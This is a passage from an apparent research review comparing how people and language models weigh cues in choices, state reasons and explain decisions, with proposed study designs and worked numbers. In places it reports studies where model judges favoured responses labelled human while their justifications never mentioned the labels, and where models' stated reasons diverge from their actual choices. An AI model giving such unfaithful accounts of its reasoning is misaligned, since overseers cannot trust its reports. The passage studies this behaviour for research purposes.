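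### Using a base rate and judging someone who does

A model may also use a cue in its own estimate and criticize a person for using the same cue. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, where one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The models estimated the chance that each was the doctor, then learned that one of them had performed surgery and estimated it again. The correct way to combine the information is

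odds after the news = odds before × (share of doctors who perform surgery / share of nurses who do)

The models' second estimates were close to this formula's, as people's were in an earlier study by Cao and colleagues. However, the models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery, in which case the person who operated must be the doctor. The order of the questions affected how fully Claude used this information. Its second estimate was 100% every time when it had already stated that no nurses perform surgery, but typically 95% when it made the estimate first.

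When a person reasoned in the same way, saying that a man was more likely than a woman to be the surgeon, the models rated that person's competence and morality negatively, even more so than people had. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the estimate depends only on probabilities, while a judgment of the speaker may also depend on whether it was appropriate to voice a stereotype. Lower ratings of the person's morality could therefore be consistent with the models' own estimates. Lower ratings of competence are harder to defend, because the person had used the information correctly.

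## Comparing people and models on reasons and choices together

Most of the studies so far either compare people's choices with models' choices or check one group's stated reasons against its own choices. A study that did both would produce four sets of weights: those people state, those inferred from their choices, and the same two for the model. With all four, a researcher can tell whether people and models differ in how they choose or only in how they describe their choices.

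### A design that measures all four

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people looking for a flat and a language model weigh rent, journey time and floor area. The study could run as follows:

1. Make up pairs of flats with randomized cues, as in a conjoint experiment, and give people and the model the same pairs with the same instructions. Randomize which flat comes first as well, so that position counts as a cue.
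2. Show some pairs twice, to people later in the session and to the model in a new conversation.
3. Ask a random half of the people only to choose. Ask the other half to choose, then give their main reason in one sentence and divide 100 points among the cues. Split the model's conversations in the same way.
4. Mix the sentences from people and the model, and code them all with one scheme, without telling the coder where each came from.
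5. Where stated and revealed importance disagree, make the two flats equal on each disputed cue in turn and see which edit changes more choices.

The revealed weights come from the half that only chose, and the stated weights come from the half that also gave reasons. If the second half's choices imply different weights from the first half's, asking for reasons has changed how people or the model chose.

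Repeating a question shows whether a surprising answer is a slip or part of a consistent way of reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday causal reasoning. In a replication with new participants, people who saw a question twice tended to make the same errors both times and justified them, so treating those errors as noise would miss a consistent way of reasoning.

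Coders need to be unaware of the source of a response because knowing it can change their judgment. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had language models compare pairs of responses labelled by origin. The models favoured responses labelled as a human's over those labelled as a language model's, and swapping the labels changed up to 22% of verdicts in a test on creative writing. None of the models' justifications mentioned the labels.

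Removing the labels may not be enough, because the style of a text can reveal its source. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models imitating students' spoken reasoning were too coherent, wordy and confident. Limiting people and models to one sentence each reduces this problem. The researcher can also ask coders afterwards to guess the source of each sentence, and check whether their codes depend on the guess. If a language model does the coding, people should code a sample too, since *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) found leading models slightly less reliable than human coders.

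In the final step, as in a hint test, the researcher has to allow for choices that would have changed by chance. Freedman and Toni used a similar test to show that the cues models named mattered less than the ones a regression identified. People may remember the original pair, so the researcher can show the edited version to a different random group.

### Four sets of weights

Suppose the study gives these results, with each cue's importance as a share of the total. The numbers are invented.

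| Source | Rent | Journey | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| People's words | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Model's choices | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Model's words | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A simple measure of the distance between two sets of shares *a* and *b* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½ · Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

The distance between two sets is the share of importance that would have to move between cues to turn one set into the other. Between people's stated reasons and the model's, it is ½ · (1/6 + 0 + 1/6) = 1/6. Comparing each pair of the four sets gives six distances.

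| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| People's words and the model's words | 1/6 |
| People's choices and the model's choices | 1/3 |
| People's words and people's choices | 1/6 |
| The model's words and the model's choices | 1/3 |
| The model's words and people's choices | 0 |
| People's words and the model's choices | 1/6 |

When choosing, people ignore floor area, while the model gives it a third of the total weight. A study of stated reasons alone would miss this, because those reasons suggest that people and the model have similar priorities, with people caring slightly more about floor area. The difference in their choices is twice as large and in the opposite direction.

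Suppose one flat is a step cheaper, while the other is a step closer and a step larger. People choose the cheaper flat, by 2/3 to 1/3. The model chooses the other flat, also by 2/3 to 1/3, although its stated reasons would lead a reader to expect the cheaper one. A researcher who compared the model's stated reasons with people's choices would find a perfect match and might wrongly conclude that the model chooses as people do.

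Shares don't show whether each effect is positive or negative, so the researcher has to check separately whether people and the model both prefer larger flats. Random error also inflates the distance, so the researcher should measure the distance between two random halves of the same group, as with cosine similarity.

Shares also work only for decisions in which each cue has a fairly steady weight. For other tasks, researchers can fit a different behavioural model to both people and language models. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) did this for a task in which people and models gathered evidence about which of several buttons was biased towards red. It compared them on shared parameters, such as memory and choice bias, and found that extended reasoning moved the models' inferences closer to people's.

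### When asking for a reason changes the choice

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much asking models for reasons affects their choices. They used an American survey on affordable housing, in which people said whether they would support a new development 2 miles from their home and one an eighth of a mile away. Models answered the same questions while playing imaginary residents, each with a given political party and type of housing.

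Three models answered in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. Each model gave 360 answers per format to questions about supporting or voting for the two developments. The table shows how many answers with an explanation differed from the matching answer without one.

| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
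|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

When the models explained first, their answers therefore differed in between a fifth and just over a third of cases. Some of these differences could be chance, since the models' settings allowed randomness and each prompt ran only once in each format. The middle column, where the explanation followed the choice, helps to judge how many, because an explanation cannot affect a choice already made, though it may have affected later answers in the same session. Qwen and Gemma hardly changed their answers when they explained afterwards, so explaining first probably caused most of their changes. Phi changed its answers only about 9 percentage points more often when it explained first than when it explained afterwards.

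Such changes can nearly cancel out in an average. When the models explained first, average support on a four-point scale fell by 0.36 points for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen. It fell by only 0.01 for Phi, because 15.3% of its answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive. All three models also mentioned distance more often in their explanations when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points.

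All of these answers came from models. The people in the survey chose without explaining, and Cai and colleagues say the effect on people is untested here. Ge and colleagues cite older studies, including one by Wilson and Schooler from 1991, in which putting reasons into words changed people's judgments and preferences. The joint design avoids this effect by estimating revealed weights from people who gave no reasons and from conversations in which models gave none. Adding a third group that explains before choosing would show whether the effect is larger for models than for people.

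This solution does not fully work for reasoning models, because turning the reasoning off may change how the model weighs information. Researchers should therefore report results with reasoning on and off separately, and compare people with whichever version the public uses.

### The average person and the individuals

An average can fail to match any individual. The human weights of (2/3, 1/3, 0) could come from two equal groups, one that looks only at rent (1, 0, 0) and one that cares mainly about the journey (1/3, 2/3, 0). Each group is then 1/3 away from the average, as are the model's choices. The model's choices are also 1/3 away from the second group, while the two groups are 2/3 apart. Comparing the model with the average would therefore make it look unusual among people, even though it is closer to half of them than the other half is.

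Averages can also make a model look more human than it is. In the housing survey, people supported the nearer development less, and support fell more among homeowners than among renters. Cai and colleagues measured this difference between owners and renters for each party, then averaged the three differences. A more negative number means support fell further among owners.

| Group | People | Qwen 2.5 14B |
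|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 |
| Average | −0.285 | −0.242 |

Of the eight models tested, Qwen came closest to people and was the only one whose average met the researchers' standard for equivalence. But it showed little of the difference found among Republicans and exaggerated the difference among Independents, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average. Qwen's average also shifted by 0.367, more than the effect itself, depending on which distance the survey asked about first.

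A model's repeated answers are not a substitute for a sample of people. Among residents with the same party and type of housing, Qwen's answers typically varied a tenth as much as people's. Cai and colleagues also used the half-sum distance to compare the shares of residents giving each answer. It averaged 0.561 between Qwen and people, compared with 0.098 between two samples drawn from the human answers.

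Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, found a similar lack of variation among models in an auction game. Sellers chose a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, in each of 60 rounds. The standard deviation of people's prices was 23.3, compared with 7.6 to 11.7 for three models, each playing 40 sellers with different personal details. Average profits were nearly the same, at 32.8 for people and 33.0 to 34.5 for the models, so the difference in behaviour would not have been visible from profits alone. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment, the models' prices had a correlation above 0.99 with those from the first run.

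In the joint design, researchers can use repeated pairs to separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency. If each person also makes enough choices to estimate their own weights, researchers can calculate how far each person's weights are from every other person's and from the model's. The model is unusual if its weights are further from most people's than theirs are from one another's.

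### How far human disagreement limits agreement

Disagreement among people also limits how well a model can match them. If 70% of people choose one of two flats, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always chooses the more popular flat agrees with a random person 70% of the time, the highest rate possible without information about the individual. It agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, even though its choices vary less than theirs. A model that chose that flat 70% of the time would reproduce the group's split but match individuals only 58% of the time.

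In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated such a limit for judgments about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Volunteers made 21,263 judgments, each with the help of a short explanation of what to look for. Always predicting the more common answer for each combination of text and explanation would match 72.9% of individual judgments. The researchers' predictor matched 71.0% on new texts, which is close to that limit.

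However, the 72.9% is probably too high. Each combination received only about four judgments, so luck partly determines which answer is more common. If four people guess at random, the more common answer matches 69% of their guesses on average. Using one group's majority to predict another group's answers would give a better estimate.

Another approach is to test whether a model fits into a group as well as one of its members does. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one person at a time with a language model and recalculated the group's agreement, using

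*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For movie ratings, replacing a person with the model left *α* about the same (p = 0.004 in a test where a small value supports equivalence). For judgments about political claims, the test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.155), but this does not prove that the model differed from the people. The test is easier to pass when people hardly agree with each other, because replacing one of them then changes *α* little. Passing it does not show that the model weighs the cues as people do, since people with quite different weights can agree equally often.

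### A person's report and a model's chain of thought

Stated weights are comparable only if people and the model report them in the same way. People usually explain a choice after making it, while a chain of thought comes before the choice. If a researcher found the chain of thought more accurate, the difference in timing could be the cause.

A model's chain of thought is closest to a person thinking aloud, while a reason the model gives after its answer corresponds to a person's later explanation. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared 1,346 usable transcripts from 236 people thinking aloud with the reasoning of 15 models on the same 30 problems. Because the problems had right and wrong solutions, the comparison does not show how people and models report their preferences.

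Even when people and models report their reasoning at the same stage, their reports are only partly alike. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that spoken steps can influence a person's reasoning much as written steps influence a model's, but that both can misrepresent what produced the answer. Similarities between people and models can also be superficial. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model wrote longer chains of thought about sentences that people find hard to understand, but it also often wrote around 1,000 tokens about the simple sentences used for comparison, more than any reader would need.

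People's reports can still add information that their choices lack. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had 72 people think aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model then proposed decision rules for each person, written as short programs, and a computer tested them on choices the language model had not seen. Giving the language model the transcripts as well as the choices changed the family of the best rule for 69.4% of people. It also improved the average fit to the unseen choices, although the fit improved for only 59.7% of people.

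Some of the 69.4% may come from the search, since the language model could propose different rules each time it ran. Running the search twice on choices alone would show how often this changes the best rule. Two of the families are also similar. One calculates a value for each gamble and subtracts, while the other adjusts the gains, losses and probabilities before comparing them. A change from one to the other need not mean that the person's weights look very different.

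### Can a model explain why people choose?

In the flat example, the model's words describe people's choices perfectly. It is tempting to conclude that the model understands why people choose the flats they do. Wang argued in May 2026 that evidence of this kind does not justify that conclusion, because three different claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Question it leaves open |
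|---|---|---|
| The model predicts people's choices | Accurate predictions of new choices | Why people made them |
| The model produces good rationales | Readers or experts find them convincing | Whether those reasons led to the choices |
| The model explains people's decisions | Tests of a specific cause that a mere storyteller would fail | Whether the explanation holds for other people and tasks |

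A system can pass the first two kinds of test without passing the third. For example, one program could predict that Mara will take the cheaper flat, and another could read the prediction and write a convincing reason for her choice. Together they would score well on accuracy and plausibility without containing any information about how Mara decided.

Wang therefore sets four requirements for claiming that a model explains a decision. The researcher has to say exactly what the explanation is about, such as a person's sensitivity to losses. The evidence has to rule out the kind of storyteller just described. The test has to suit the claim, so a researcher studying losses has to change which outcomes count as losses, while one studying attention might use eye tracking. The conclusion should cover only the people and decisions tested.

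The most developed attempt to train a model to explain human choices is by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B problems with two gambles and had it write its reasoning, then predict the percentage of people who would choose each one. The training reward was

reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

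with a small bonus for a well-formed answer. Training on 13,102 problems reduced the model's typical error on new ones from about 26 percentage points to 12. Its reasoning discussed expected values and people's dislike of risk most often. Twenty researchers and students compared its reasoning with the untrained model's, without seeing the predictions, and found it more reasonable 61.5% of the time.

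Zhu and colleagues then gave each model the other's reasoning and had it make a new prediction. The errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

| Reasoning supplied | Untrained model's error | Trained model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 26 points | 12 points |
| The other model's | 15 points | 26 points |

Almost all of the improvement transferred with the reasoning, which is good evidence that the trained model's predictions depend on what it writes. However, the researchers removed only the final formatted prediction before the swap. If the reasoning already included an estimate, such as about 70% of people choosing B, the other model could have copied it.

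The swap is also about how the model predicts, not how people choose. Versions of Qwen trained to give percentages without reasoning were just as accurate, with typical errors of about 12 points. This supports Wang's distinction, since a model can predict people's choices equally well with or without an explanation.

Two of the study's control experiments provide a more direct test, because the researchers knew what caused the choices. They replaced the human data with choices generated by a fixed rule, one of the methods Wang recommends. When the rule was to take the higher expected value, the model's reasoning soon focused on expected values. When the rule was to prefer the gamble with fewer possible outcomes, the model learned to predict the choices well. Its reasoning also mentioned complexity more often, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the factors it mentioned.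 The reasoning therefore included the true cause but gave more space to several factors that had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prompt, which still asked about people's choices, was partly responsible.

Another difficulty is that the model predicts how a group behaves. If 71% of people choose gamble B, the 29% who choose A presumably have different reasons, and some people on each side may have chosen carelessly. A single explanation of the percentage might therefore not be true of any one person. Zhu and colleagues also expect this kind of training to bring out theories the model already contains, not to produce new ones.

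Shu and colleagues (October 2026) trained a model to write explanations for a different purpose, to help people decide correctly. The model received a higher reward when the predictor described earlier predicted that its explanation would lead people to the right answer about who wrote a text. In a randomized experiment, people with these explanations were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, at least 8 percentage points more than people with explanations from models trained in other ways. People in the earlier data collection, who had ordinary explanations from leading models, were right 51.3% of the time.

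This result shows that training on human decisions can make explanations more useful, but it is not evidence against Wang. The explanations describe what people should look for, not why anyone decided as they did. They could also help people without reflecting how the model judges a text, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted words.

Wang considers the objection that people's own explanations are often wrong too, so holding models to a higher standard is unfair. Wang replies that psychologists do not accept people's reports as proof of causes either, and test those reports under controlled conditions. This reply is convincing, but Wang's paper reports no experiments. It therefore shows that the current evidence is insufficient, not that models' explanations of people are wrong. Zhu and colleagues have shown that a model's reasoning can improve its predictions and partly adapt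 to a known cause, but they have not tested whether changing a cause named in the reasoning changes what people choose.

The joint design could provide that test. The model in the flat example may describe people's choices correctly only because it has learned common beliefs about what matters in a flat, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers. The researcher could show it choices by an unusual group, such as retired people who care about floor area and don't commute, and ask why they chose those flats. A second model, told only that people had been choosing flats, would serve as the storyteller. The first model might name floor area and the second rent. If making the floor areas equal then changed the group's choices more than making the rents equal did, the first model would have identified a cause that common beliefs would have missed.
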